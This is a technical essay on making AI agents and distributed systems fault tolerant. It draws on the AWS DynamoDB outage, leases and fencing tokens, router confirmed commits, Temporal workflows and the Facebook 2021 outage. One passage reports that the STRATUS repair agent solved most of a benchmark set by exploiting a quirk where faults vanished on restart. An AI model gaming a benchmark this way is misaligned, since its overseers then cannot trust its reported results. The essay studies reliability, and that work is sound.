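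The other two Enactors were working alongside the delayed one as usual, and no watchdog had declared it dead. But the same danger arises when a watchdog mistakes a slow worker for a dead one and starts a replacement. The old worker can then resume and overwrite the newer work.

### Why the other Enactors could not repair it

The next plan should have corrected the mistake within moments, but every update failed. Each update also had to set a rollback record pointing to the plan it replaced, so that operators could return to it, and the two changes had to succeed together or not at all. The plan in force no longer existed, and the code could not handle a rollback record that pointed to nothing. DynamoDB ran three Enactors to protect against a broken machine, but this fault stopped all three.

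The engineers' recovery tools also depended on a working Enactor. Hundreds of alarms went off, and according to Kazuya's transcript the engineers took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly to the cause. They had identified the DNS problem by 12:38 am and restored the records by 2:25 am. Customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes, as cached copies of the empty DNS answer expired.

AWS then switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide, which froze the DNS records. This was safe for DynamoDB because AWS adds capacity well before it is needed. Howard said the team had fixed and validated the software by 22 October and installed it in every region by 28 October.

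Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that the redundant workers, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback record were all meant to improve reliability. After the outage, AWS built a formal model, a mathematical description of the states the system can reach. Later changes to the original design had introduced the flaw, so a model made at the design stage would have missed it unless engineers had kept the model up to date. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, reproduced a simplified version of the flaw from AWS's summary and a few assumptions, using a tool that explores the possible orders of events.

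### What a lease guarantees

A lease limits how long a silent worker can block others. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines it as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited period. Gray and Cheriton designed it for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, it can use its copy without checking with the server, and nobody can change the file on the server without the holder's approval.

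In their example, a workstation gets a 10-second lease on a program file. If it opens the file again after 5 seconds, it does not need to contact the server. If someone wants to install a new version while the workstation is unreachable, the server waits for the lease to expire and then accepts the change. The server does not have to work out whether the workstation has crashed, because the lease expires at the same time either way.

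This works only if the clocks roughly agree. The holder must also stop early enough to allow for the time the lease took to arrive. If the server grants a term t<sub>s</sub>, the message takes d to reach the holder, and the clocks may differ by ε, the holder can safely use the lease for

t<sub>c</sub> = max(0, t<sub>s</sub> − d − ε).

With a 60-second lease, a 2-second delay and a 1-second allowance for clock error, the holder can rely on the lease for 57 seconds. If the server's clock runs too fast or the holder's runs too slow, the server may give the lease to another holder while the first is still using it. The opposite errors only cause unnecessary renewals.

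A short lease frees the file sooner after a crash, but the client must renew it more often. In Gray and Cheriton's model, one request to the server covers 1 + Rt<sub>c</sub> reads, where R is the number of reads per second and t<sub>c</sub> is how many seconds the client can use the lease. They measured 0.864 reads per second, so a 10-second lease covers about 9.6 reads and cuts the checking traffic to about a tenth. Longer leases reduced traffic only slightly more.

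A lease of a few seconds would often be too short for agents. *Token Coherence* (2026) describes a protocol for agents that share documents, in which a lease could expire before the model had finished generating its text. When that happened, the system reverted a valid write. The paper gives no formula for a safe lease length, because that would require a statistical model of how long language models take to respond.

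### Fencing tokens

Many systems use a lease as an exclusive right to do a job. A worker might check that its lease is still valid and then write its result to shared storage. This is unsafe because the lease can expire between the check and the write (Kleppmann, 2016). The worker's process can pause in that gap, for example to reclaim unused memory, which has occasionally taken minutes. The network can also delay the write, as GitHub's network once delayed messages for about 90 seconds. Moving the check closer to the write shortens the gap but doesn't eliminate it.

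The remedy is a fencing token, a number that the lock service issues with each lease and increases every time. The worker sends its token with each write. The storage records the highest token it has received and refuses any write with a lower one. The timeline below uses Kleppmann's tokens, 33 and 34, with times added for a 60-second lease:

| Time | Event | Highest token in storage |
|---|---|---|
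| 0 s | Worker A gets the lease with token 33 and reads the file | 33 |
| 50 s | A checks its lease, finds 10 seconds left, and freezes before writing | 33 |
| 60 s | A's lease expires | 33 |
| 65 s | Worker B gets the lease with token 34 and reads the file | 34 |
| 70 s | B writes with token 34, and the storage accepts | 34 |
| 95 s | A resumes and writes with token 33, and the storage refuses | 34 |

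Tokens prevent A's write at 95 seconds from replacing B's. They work however late the write is and do not depend on any clock. etcd, a system that programs use to coordinate with each other, comes with two small demonstration programs that reproduce the fault and the remedy.

In the timeline, both workers send their tokens with reads as well as writes. If B sent its token only with its write, the storage would not receive token 34 until 70 seconds. A write from A at 67 seconds would succeed, and B would overwrite it with a version based on the older file. Kleppmann therefore advises requiring tokens for every access made under the lock.

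The lock service must also never issue the same number twice, even after a crash. A counter kept on one machine may be lost if that machine fails, and counters on several machines can get out of sync. Kleppmann thinks the machines would probably need a consensus protocol just to issue the tokens.

### Which number would have stopped the delayed Enactor

A rule that refused any plan older than the one in force would have stopped the delayed Enactor from installing its old plan. In Howard's illustration, which uses invented numbers, that Enactor was still working on plan 110 when another had already installed plan 145. Numbering each grant of the lock would not have prevented the DynamoDB outage, because the delayed Enactor eventually won the lock and held it validly when it wrote its plan, so its lock number would have been the highest.

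The Enactors already had a way to enforce such a rule. Each update began by deleting the lock record with its expected contents, and the whole update failed if the record had changed. A record of the current plan's number could have worked the same way. The delayed Enactor would have read 145 and stopped. If another Enactor had instead changed the number just after the delayed one read it, the delayed one's update would have failed.

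The rule would also stop operators from deliberately returning to an older plan, unless they reissued it under a new number. AWS announced that it would fix the flaw and add protections against applying incorrect plans, but it did not describe those protections. The clean-up process chose plans to delete by age. It would not have emptied the address if it had also checked, in the same step as the deletion, whether the plan was in force.

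### Services that do not check tokens

Fencing works only if the storage checks the fencing token before accepting a write. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a memory system for agents, issues these tokens with its locks but does not check them on ordinary storage writes. An agent with an outdated token can still write unless its own code prevents it.

Checking the token earlier, in the program that hands out work, is not enough, because the failure may have made that program's list of live workers wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point and recommends testing such systems with results that arrive after another worker has taken over the job. A test that only kills workers would miss this case, because a dead worker never sends anything late.

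If the target cannot check fencing tokens, an operator can put a broker in front of it. In *Claim Plane* (2026), the broker is a trusted program through which coding agents can change files. It rechecks the lease on every request and records each change before making it. Each new lease comes with a higher fencing token. An agent that can also reach the files directly can bypass the broker.

Many services an agent uses, such as a mail server or a supplier's ordering system, cannot accept a token. A broker can refuse new orders from an outdated agent, but it cannot recall one already sent. Suppose the stock agent sends an order just before its lease expires, and it takes two minutes to reach the supplier. The replacement may check the supplier's list after one minute, find no order and place another. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) therefore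 treats a new token only as a way to block the old worker, not as evidence that the old worker's action did not happen.

Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that prevent damage. An ordinary lease is good enough to keep two agents from summarising the same document, but not to keep them from both ordering the same parts, unless the supplier can recognise duplicate orders.

### Lease renewals that expired before they finished

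DynamoDB was working again by 2:25 am, but AWS still could not start new virtual machines in the region. Its EC2 service runs customers' virtual machines on physical servers, and a manager program holds a lease on each server. To keep the lease, the manager must successfully check the server's state every few minutes. These checks depended on DynamoDB, so they began failing at 11:48 pm, and the leases gradually expired.

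Virtual machines that were already running were unaffected. But EC2 does not start new virtual machines on a server without a lease, so customers who requested them got insufficient-capacity errors. EC2 treated the expired leases as a shortage of servers, although the servers were working and the leases had expired because of a fault in the manager's database.

When DynamoDB recovered, the manager tried to renew the leases across the whole region. It had so many to renew that the attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse. It has not published the number of servers or the time limits, but an example with invented figures shows how it can happen.

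Suppose the manager can process 50 leases a second and has 12,000 servers, each of which needs a check every 5 minutes. That is normally 40 checks a second, which it can handle. Now all 12,000 leases need renewal at once, and each attempt times out after 2 minutes:

- In the first 2 minutes, the manager renews 6,000 leases. The other 6,000 attempts time out, and each server's new attempt joins the back of the queue.
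- In the next 2 minutes, the manager works through the 6,000 expired attempts, which achieves nothing. By the time it reaches the new ones, they have expired too.
- After 5 minutes, the first 6,000 leases also start to come up for renewal. Those requests join the same queue and expire there.

The manager is now fully busy and renews no leases, although it could handle the normal load. Engineers call a failure metastable when it continues after its original cause is gone. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable.

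AWS had no established procedure for recovering from the collapse. After trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 am and restarted some of the manager's hosts. The restarts emptied the queues, and by 5:28 am every server had a lease again. Recovering the leases took about three hours, longer than the DynamoDB failure that had caused them to expire. In the example, discarding the expired attempts would have the same effect as the restarts, because the manager could process the 6,000 new attempts in 2 minutes.

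The recovery then overloaded the program that distributes network settings to new virtual machines, creating a large backlog. Machines cannot communicate without these settings, so until 10:36 am, customers could start machines that had no working connection.

AWS said it would add tests of the manager's recovery process and limit incoming work in the distribution systems based on queue length. Agents that restart after a long outage of their lease service could overload that service in the same way. Spreading out the renewals or temporarily lengthening the leases would reduce the peak load.

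### Health checks that removed healthy machines

The missing network settings caused the third failure. AWS's Network Load Balancers distribute incoming requests among a customer's machines. A separate system regularly checks these machines and the load balancers' own nodes. If one fails a check, the system removes it from DNS.

From 5:30 am, this system was putting new machines into service before their network settings had arrived. Some checks failed even though the load balancer's node and the machines behind it were healthy. The system took them out of service, put them back when a later check passed, and removed them again when another failed. These changes increased the load on the checking system until its checks ran late. The delays triggered an automatic response that takes a load balancer's capacity out of service across a whole zone (a separate group of data centres). Customers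 whose remaining machines could not carry the traffic saw connection errors.

Unlike a failed liveness check in Kubernetes, a failed check here only stopped requests to the machines, so they could return to service at once. In Lambda, an AWS service that runs short programs on request, the same check failures caused other software to shut machines down. EC2 could not reliably supply replacements, so Lambda ran short of capacity.

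AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 am. At 9:36 am, engineers turned off the automatic removal of zones, which restored all the healthy capacity and ended the connection errors. They left this protection off until 2:09 pm, after EC2 had recovered.

AWS announced a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks make it shift traffic away from a zone. Customers already had some control over when load balancers shift traffic, through settings described in AWS's *Using load balancer target group health thresholds to improve availability*. Howard's talk gives the dates of the DNS repair but covers only DynamoDB, so it does not show whether the new limit or the EC2 changes are in place.

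Suppose an application runs in three zones, each able to carry half the total traffic. If faulty checks remove two zones, the third receives twice as much traffic as it can handle. Limiting the load balancer to removing one zone prevents this overload, because the remaining two can carry all the traffic.

Such a limit has a drawback when the failures are real. If two zones have failed and the load balancer can remove only one, about half the requests go to a dead zone. That makes little difference in this example, because the healthy zone could serve only half the traffic anyway. But if each zone could carry all the traffic, removing both dead zones would keep the application fully working, and the limit would cause half its requests to fail. An operator therefore has to set the limit according to each zone's spare capacity.

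## Router changes that undo themselves unless confirmed

Engineers usually change a router's settings over the same network the router serves, so a wrong setting can cut the connection they need to correct it. Someone then has to reach the router through a separate emergency line, if there is one, or travel to the site. An AI agent locked out this way can do nothing more, even if it is working perfectly.

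Many routers offer a safeguard called confirmed commit. The router applies a change, then restores its old settings unless it receives confirmation within a limited time.

### How confirmed commit works

*NETCONF Protocol* (Enns, 2011), also known as RFC 6241, sets out the standard for programs that configure network devices. A program opens a session with the router and edits a draft of its settings. An ordinary commit puts the draft into force. A confirmed commit does the same but also starts a timer on the router, which runs for 600 seconds unless the program sets another limit. If an ordinary commit follows before the timer runs out, the change becomes permanent. Otherwise, the router must restore its previous settings.

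The term "confirmed commit" is misleading because such a commit still needs confirming, as RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013) points out. A program can send several in a row, each of which resets the timer. If no confirmation comes, the router returns to its state before the first one. According to Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*, a program can postpone the deadline forever this way. An agent's harness should not do this from a separate thread, because the thread could keep a bad change in force after the agent had stalled.

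Under the standard, if the session that made the change ends for any reason before the confirmation, the router restores the old settings without waiting for the timer. Some good changes also break the session, such as giving the router a new address, so a program can mark a change as persistent. A persistent change survives the end of the session, and any later session can confirm it by supplying a matching code. A contributor to the IETF mailing list, where engineers discuss internet standards, called this the option's main benefit. He read the standard as still requiring a router that restarts to undo a persistent change, whereas the clarification in the errata would let the change survive, so an operator who depends on either behaviour has to test it.

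### An agent that locks itself out

Suppose an agent has to block a range of internet addresses that an attacker is using, but makes the range so wide that it includes the agent's own address. The agent sends the firewall rule as a confirmed commit with a limit of 300 seconds. The firewall silently drops the agent's packets, so the router still counts the session as open and the lost-session rule does not apply.

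| Time | Agent | Router | Timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Sends the confirmed commit | Applies the rule and keeps a copy of the old settings | Starts at 300 s |
| 2 s | Sends a test request | Drops the request | 298 s left |
| 32 s | Gets no answer, and its run ends | Keeps enforcing the rule | 268 s left |
| 300 s | Does nothing | Restores the old settings | Runs out |
| 310 s | A new run connects | Accepts the connection | Off |

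Customers in the blocked range lose their connection for five minutes. With an ordinary commit, they would stay disconnected until somebody reached the router another way.

The agent can stop safely at any point in this sequence because the router holds both the old settings and the timer and can recover without hearing from the agent. As with a lease, the router does not have to work out whether the agent has failed. If the agent was only slow to confirm a good change, the router still undoes it, and the agent has to make the change again.

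People also cause such false alarms by forgetting to confirm. In *junos config commit question*, a thread on the NANOG mailing list for network operators, one engineer says he sets a five-minute limit and then a kitchen timer for three minutes, because otherwise he forgets. DeLong (2022) replied that a single command restores the lost changes.

An agent's time limit has to cover its tests and its slowest model call. If a call can take four minutes, a 300-second limit leaves one minute for everything else. Ordinary code can run the check instead of the agent. In Juniper's *confirmed commit from platform*, a management program makes the change, runs a check on the device, and confirms only if the check succeeds. If the check doesn't return a result in time, the job counts as failed.

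An agent should test a router change before confirming it. Many firewalls keep passing traffic for connections that are already open, so the agent's session can keep working under a rule that refuses every new one. It is safer to mark the change as persistent and confirm it from a new session, which shows that new connections work. The test should also include customers' traffic, since a router can accept the agent's connections while blocking everyone else's.

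### When going back is unsafe

Restoring the router's old settings does not undo what happened while the new ones were in force. If the agent opens a port by mistake and an intruder copies a database through it in the first minute, the intruder still has the data after the router closes the port at 300 seconds. For such a change, a shorter time limit reduces the exposure, but checking the change before the commit is more useful than a rollback at either limit.

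The old settings can also become unsafe while the timer runs. Suppose an engineer closes a vulnerable port on the same router two minutes after the agent's change. If the agent never confirms, the router may reopen the port when it restores the old settings. Enns warns about this and strongly recommends that programs lock the configuration before editing it, so that nobody else can change it meanwhile. The lock does not prevent changes outside the router. If a technician unplugs a cable that the old settings relied on, the router will go back to sending traffic down it.

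Each timer also covers only one router. If an agent installs a new encryption key at both ends of a link, confirms one end and then crashes, the other end returns to the old key and the link fails. An agent could reduce this risk by testing both ends before confirming either, though it could still crash between the two confirmations.

### Undo for agents that operate computer systems

Agents do not yet make many router changes on live networks. *NetConfArena* (2026), a test of agents that configure routers, notes that few operators would let an agent change a production network directly. Researchers have gone further with agents that repair cloud systems, where a failed repair can make an outage worse.

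*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that detect, diagnose and repair faults in systems run on Kubernetes. Before a repair, STRATUS records the system's state. It then runs up to 20 commands and compares a severity score from before and after. The score rises with the number of alerts, broken service targets and unhealthy machines. If the score has not gone up, STRATUS keeps the repair. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest. STRATUS blocks any command it cannot undo, or replaces it with one it can. For example, it moves a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

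To measure what undo contributes, Chen and colleagues ran three versions of STRATUS on 13 repair problems, all with the model GPT-4o:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 s | $0.16 |
| Retries from wherever the last attempt ended | 3 | 1,222 s | $0.93 |
| Retries after undoing the last attempt | 9 | 812 s | $0.88 |

The best competing agent solved six. Retrying without undo hardly helped, because each failed repair made the problem harder for the next attempt. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but solving six more with the same model is a large difference. A second set of 18 problems is weaker evidence. STRATUS solved nine, but in eight of the problems it exploited the fact that the artificial fault vanished when the failed programs restarted. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work on lasting faults such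 as a wrong setting.

STRATUS limits the damage from a bad repair, but it does not stop safely the way the router does. Its repair agent judges the result and calls the undo agent, so both have to be running. If STRATUS crashed after the fifth of ten commands, reversing those five would require something outside it to hold its list of commands and a timer. Users are also affected by the failed repair until the undo finishes. In an example from the paper, a faulty software version raises the severity from 15 to 30 before STRATUS brings it back to 15.

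The proof that STRATUS never leaves a system in a worse state than before assumes that every undo is exact. Chen and colleagues concede that this is hard to achieve when a program has its own internal state or interacts with outside services. STRATUS is unusual in offering undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and finds that rollback of outside effects, such as payments, is even rarer.

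### Actions that an agent cannot take back

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a system that restores a coding agent's files from a snapshot if a step goes wrong. Restoring files cannot unsend an email or shut down a rented cloud machine. A workflow system can shut down the machine by running a separate command as a compensating step.

An agent may also not know whether there is anything to undo. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on 12 business tasks, such as renewing a subscription. It ran each trial once normally and once with a fault in which the service carried out the request but its reply never arrived. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. With the fault, they succeeded in only 46.7% of the trials whose normal run had succeeded. When agents simply retried, they duplicated an action in 53% of trials. A log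 kept on the agent's side hardly helped (52%), because it recorded what the agent had sent but not what the service had done. On the three tasks where the service could recognise a repeated request, the agents succeeded every time with no duplicates. Tests on commercial models showed a similar gap between normal and faulty runs.

Confirmed commit avoids most of this uncertainty. If the reply to the first commit gets lost, the agent can stop, and the old settings will be in force after the deadline whether or not the router received the change. Only a lost reply to the confirmation leaves the agent unsure which settings will remain, and it can find out by reading the router's settings in a new session.

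Some recent systems apply the same default to irreversible actions by holding them back. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent prepare such an action but releases it only when the whole group of steps is ready. *Cordon* (2026) also stages irreversible actions and checks them before release. If the stock agent crashed before release, its order would never be sent. Holding an action back works only when later steps do not need its result. An agent that must know the supplier's delivery date before booking a lorry has to send the order first.

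### The Facebook outage of 4 October 2021

Automatically reversing changes and holding back orders put a single device or agent into a safe state. Facebook's name servers also had an automatic response that was sensible for each machine, but it made a large outage worse on 4 October 2021.

According to Facebook (2021), an engineer ran a command during routine maintenance to assess the capacity of the company's backbone, the private network that links its data centres. The command instead took down every connection in the backbone. A checking tool should have blocked it, but a bug in the tool let it through.

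Facebook also had smaller sites that connected the backbone to the public internet and housed the name servers, which answer DNS lookups. Other networks found these servers through routes that the sites announced using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to exchange information about where to send traffic. If a name server could not reach the data centres, it withdrew its routes, because this was treated as a sign that its own network connection was faulty. With the backbone down, none of the sites could reach the data centres, so they all withdrew their routes, and nobody could reach the name servers even though they were still working.

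Facebook's engineers were then locked out of their routers too, on a much larger scale. Their normal access and their separate emergency network were both down, and the loss of the name servers had broken many of their investigation tools. They had to send people to the data centres, where security measures against intruders slowed them down. The outage lasted more than five hours, according to Data Center Frontier's *Facebook*.

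A timer on each backbone router that undid unconfirmed changes might have shortened Facebook's outage considerably, if the command changed settings the routers could restore. ThousandEyes' *4 reasons facebook went down so badly last week* calls it a configuration command, but Facebook did not explain what it changed or whether its routers had such timers.

### Why a safe action for one site harmed them all

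Suppose ten sites answer name lookups and one loses its link to the data centres. That site can safely withdraw its routes, because lookups then go to the other nine and users notice little. But if all ten withdraw their routes, lookups fail everywhere.

The likely cause of a missing signal also depends on how many sites lose contact. If only one site out of ten does, the fault is most likely in its own connection, but if all ten do at once, it is most likely in something they share, and removing the sites cannot repair it. Each name server tested only its own connection, so it could not distinguish these cases. Kubernetes can, because its control plane monitors every machine.

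Facebook could have exempted a few sites from the rule so that they always kept their routes. Alternatively, a site could withdraw its routes only after checking over the public internet that other sites are still answering. But the last two sites could each find the other working and then withdraw at the same moment.

Keeping the routes would have kept name lookups working, and perhaps some of the engineers' tools, but the apps would still have failed because they needed data centres that the backbone could no longer reach. Facebook describes the route withdrawal as a second issue that made things worse, but does not estimate how much time it added to the outage.

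Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and restarting everything at once could also have overloaded the electrical systems and caused new crashes. Facebook brought its services back gradually, as it had practised in drills.

Confirmed commit can also undo a change on many routers at once. Suppose an agent closes a security hole on 500 routers with confirmed commits and then loses its own network connection. The routers are all working properly, but none receives a confirmation, so all 500 reopen the hole within moments of each other. The agent could change 25 routers at a time and confirm each batch before starting the next. If testing a batch takes five minutes, the whole job takes 100 minutes, and a lost connection undoes the change on at most 25 routers.

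## Timeouts, heartbeats and recovery in durable workflow systems

A router can undo an unconfirmed change on its own, but an agent's run is harder to protect because it may involve dozens of model calls, a rented cloud machine and an order that a supplier has already accepted. Durable workflow systems keep a record of the whole run, and the timers that detect failed steps, outside the agent's process. After a crash, they can clean up and often continue the run from the step where it stopped.

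### How a new process continues an old run

In durable execution, as *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* defines it, the runtime records the result of each step that interacts with the outside world. If the process dies, a new one runs the same program from the beginning. For each step with a recorded result, the runtime returns that result instead of repeating the step. The program soon reaches the first unfinished step with its variables restored and continues from there.

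Temporal, an open-source system of this kind, divides a program into a workflow, which decides what happens next, and activities, which do the outside work, such as calling a model or running a tool. Programs called workers run both. A separate server keeps the record and the timers. Suppose the stock agent's worker loses power just before it sends the order:

| Step | First process | New process |
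|---|---|---|
| Collect quotes | Asks the suppliers | Reads the recorded quotes |
| Choose a supplier | Calls the model | Reads the recorded choice |
| Get approval | Waits two days | Reads the recorded approval |
| Place the order | Loses power | Sends the order |

The workflow must make the same decisions every time it runs against the same record. A model's output varies between calls, so each model call has to be an activity with a recorded result. If the workflow called the model directly, the new process might choose a different supplier from the one the manager had approved.

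Durable workflow systems also move long waits out of the agent's process. Egger and Smith (2026), in *Timers, Timeouts, and the Art of Waiting in Temporal*, explain that the server stores each timer, so it survives a crash and uses no worker resources while it runs. One worker can have millions of timers pending. Server-side timers also help operators tell a stalled run from a slow one. When a stock agent is waiting three weeks for a delivery, the timer accounts for its silence, so the operator needs to watch for silence only while an activity is running.

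### Retrying a step instead of a run

Abnormal AI, an email security company, moved its agents to Temporal after their runs grew longer. One agent investigates suspicious emails. In the earlier system, the Kafka message queue held one message for each entire run. If a run failed, a retry queue restarted it from the beginning, and after too many failures the message went to a separate queue for later investigation. This worked well while a run involved only a few calls, but later versions of the agent made many more, and each restart repeated all of them.

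An example with invented figures shows how quickly the cost grows. Suppose each call fails 1% of the time, independently of the others:

| Calls in a run | Attempts that finish | Average calls, restarting the whole run | Average calls, retrying only the failed call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| 40 | 67% | 49 | 40.4 |
| 200 | 13% | 646 | 202 |

If the queue allowed three attempts, about 65% of the 200-call runs would never finish.

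Retrying steps individually also lets programmers handle each step's failure differently. Abnormal gives the example of a service that provides evidence. If the evidence is essential, the agent may have to withhold its verdict when the service fails. Otherwise, it can use another source or continue with less information.

Temporal still repeats a whole activity that fails partway. Restate's *why checkpointing is not production grade durable execution* describes a tool that calls an outside service, sends an email and writes to a database. If the process dies after sending the email and restarts from a checkpoint taken before the tool call, it sends the email again. Restate sells a competing product, but any system that records results only between steps has this problem. Programmers can avoid it in Temporal by making each of the three operations its own activity.

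### Temporal's four time limits

Unlike an Erlang supervisor, Temporal's server gets no signal when a worker dies, according to Temporal's *Detecting Activity failures*, so it relies on four limits:

| Temporal's name | What it limits | If the operator does not set it |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule-To-Start | Time in the queue before a worker picks up an attempt | No limit |
| Start-To-Close | Duration of one attempt | Takes the Schedule-To-Close value |
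| Schedule-To-Close | Duration of all attempts together, including waits | No limit |
| Heartbeat | Gap between heartbeats | Server does not check for heartbeats |

The operator must set a time limit on either a single attempt or all attempts together, or the server rejects the activity. The single-attempt limit restarts with each retry. Exceeding the limit on time spent in the queue never triggers a retry, because the new attempt would join the same queue. Egger and Smith consider this queue limit rarely necessary.

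Suppose an agent calls a tool that runs a large software test suite, which takes from five minutes to five hours. A one-hour limit per attempt would cut off the longest runs no matter how often the server retried them, so the limit has to exceed five hours, and the operator sets it to six. If the worker crashes one minute after starting, the server waits another 5 hours and 59 minutes before it starts a new attempt.

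A heartbeat limit of one minute removes most of that wait:

| Limits | Server notices a crash at 1 minute | A five-minute call then finishes by | A five-hour call without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour per attempt | 1 h after the start | 1 h 5 min | Never finishes |
| 6 hours per attempt | 6 h after the start | 6 h 5 min | Finishes |
| 6 hours per attempt, 1 minute between heartbeats | By 2 min after the start | 7 min | Finishes |

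These times ignore any pause before the retry. Heartbeats also help an operator meet an overall deadline. If the tests must finish within eight hours including retries, a crash that goes unnoticed for six hours leaves only two hours for the second attempt, which isn't enough for a five-hour call. With heartbeats, the second attempt can start almost eight hours before the deadline.

Temporal advises programmers to choose where to send heartbeats by considering how they know the activity is progressing, rather than by time. But a program waiting for one long reply has no natural point to send one. A post in the forum discussion *Activity timeout questions* recommends sending heartbeats from a separate thread in such cases. That thread would keep sending them even if the call hung, so the call also needs its own time limit, shorter than the limit on the attempt.

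### Heartbeats that carry checkpoints

A Temporal heartbeat can include a checkpoint that records how far the activity has got. If an attempt fails, the next one can read the last checkpoint that reached the server and continue from there. An example in Temporal's *Long-Running Activity* processes a large file, sends a heartbeat after every 100 lines, and skips ahead to the last recorded line after a crash.

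The checkpoint may be slightly out of date, because the worker does not forward every heartbeat. After sending one, it waits for 80% of the heartbeat limit, or for 60 seconds if that is shorter, and then sends only the latest. With a one-minute limit, the worker sends a heartbeat every 48 seconds, even if the activity produces one each second. The server detects a crash 12 to 60 seconds later, depending on when the last heartbeat went out, and its newest checkpoint can be up to 48 seconds old at the time of the crash.

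If an agent sends a newsletter to 1,000 customers a minute and its worker crashes just before forwarding a heartbeat, the next attempt starts from a checkpoint 48 seconds old, and about 800 customers get the newsletter twice. Reducing the heartbeat limit to 10 seconds cuts the number of duplicates to about 130. If the activity fails with an error while the worker keeps running, the worker forwards the final heartbeat immediately, so the next attempt gets the latest checkpoint.

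### Cancelling a running step

Activities also receive cancellations through heartbeats. If a user cancels a run, the server cannot interrupt the worker directly, so it sends the cancellation in its response to the activity's next heartbeat. The activity then has to act on it, for example by closing files and ending. An activity that never sends heartbeats cannot receive a cancellation from the server, and one with a one-minute heartbeat timeout may receive it 48 seconds late.

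An agent in the middle of a long tool call can therefore keep working after the user presses "stop". If the tool is deleting files, the harness should send frequent heartbeats and check for a cancellation before each deletion.

### What continues after a timeout

When an attempt exceeds its time limit, the server stops waiting and may schedule another, but it does not stop the code already running on the worker. Temporal warns that both attempts can run at the same time, so the supplier may receive the stock agent's order twice.

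The server discards any result that the old attempt reports after the timeout. This protects the workflow's record from an outdated worker, much as a fencing token protects storage, but it does not prevent duplicate orders from reaching the supplier.

The server signals the timeout to the old attempt by rejecting its next heartbeat. Egger and Smith write that an activity without heartbeats may therefore continue indefinitely. According to Temporal's documentation, however, workers in several programming languages, including Python and TypeScript, keep their own timers and cancel the activity about five seconds after the attempt's time limit or the heartbeat limit expires. In either case, the code stops only if it responds to the cancellation.

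An abandoned attempt also occupies one of the worker's slots, which limit how many activities the worker can run at once. Suppose a worker has 20 slots, and one activity hangs on every attempt and ignores cancellation. If each attempt times out after 15 minutes and the retry starts immediately on the same worker, that activity fills all 20 slots in 4 hours and 45 minutes. The worker then accepts no other work until someone restarts it.

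In 2026 the Temporal user zeev-finaloop reported a similar incident in issue 1188, *Activity not cancelled after start_to_close_timeout when heartbeat_timeout is shorter*. The issue concerns the Rust code that the Python and TypeScript libraries share. According to the report, activities with a 15-minute limit per attempt and a 3-minute heartbeat limit ran for more than five hours after the server had timed them out, and eventually filled all 20 slots. It traces the fault to code that set a timer only for the shorter of the two limits. Every successful heartbeat reset that timer, so the code never enforced the 15-minute limit on an activity that kept sending heartbeats.

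The report's best evidence is its code analysis and the production incident. Its Python test is weaker because it checks for a cancellation as soon as the workflow ends, about 10 seconds after the start. A worker that cancelled five seconds after the limit, as the documentation describes, would also fail this test. An operator who relies on these limits can run a trial activity that keeps sending heartbeats well past the limit on its attempt, and check whether the worker frees the slot.

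### Clean-up by the workflow

Because the server keeps the workflow's record, the workflow can still act after the process running the agent has died. For example, a workflow might rent a cloud machine and start an agent on it. If the machine crashes, the heartbeats stop, the server's retries run out, and the workflow receives the failure. Another worker then runs the workflow's next step, which shuts down the rented machine. Repair agents such as STRATUS lack this protection because they can undo their own commands only while they are running. The clean-up still has to wait if no working worker is available.

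Clean-up also depends on the right kind of time limit. Temporal lets operators set a time limit on a whole workflow, but when it expires, the server ends the workflow without running any more of its code, so the rented machine would stay on. Egger and Smith recommend a timer inside the workflow instead, so that its code can respond when time runs out.

In one example, a developer set a 48-hour limit on a workflow that was waiting for a message. If a manager approves a price after 47 hours, while the workers are down for maintenance, the server may end the workflow before any worker processes the approval. If the developer instead uses a timer inside the workflow, both the timer and the approval stay in the record, and the workflow handles them when a worker returns.

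A step that reverses an earlier one is called a compensating step, and a workflow that pairs steps with compensating steps is called a saga. *Durable Agents* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that an agent can easily undo the creation of a GitHub issue (an entry in a project's task list), can only partly undo a discount, and cannot undo a message to a customer. Programmers who write compensating steps have to consider these limits before the agent acts.

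The workflow should record the compensating step before it runs the original one. If it waits for confirmation that the rental succeeded and the reply gets lost, it has no instruction to shut the machine down. Recording the step first means the workflow may try to shut down a machine that never started, so the shutdown command has to handle that case.

### Steps that are safe to repeat

If the worker crashes while placing the stock agent's order, the record shows that the step started but not whether the supplier accepted the order. A retry may place a second order, but if the system doesn't retry, there may be no order.

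Retrying is safe if the operation is idempotent, meaning that performing it twice has the same effect as performing it once. Setting a stock level to 500 is idempotent, but adding 100 to it is not. For orders and payments, programmers usually send an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request and return its first answer. The key has to be the same on every attempt, so the workflow should create it from the run and the step. If the key changed between attempts, the supplier would treat a retry as a second order.

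The order's contents should also stay the same across retries. If the model writes and sends the order in one activity, a retry may produce a different quantity under the same key. Putting the model's decision in a separate activity lets the runtime record it before the order is sent, so every attempt sends the same order.

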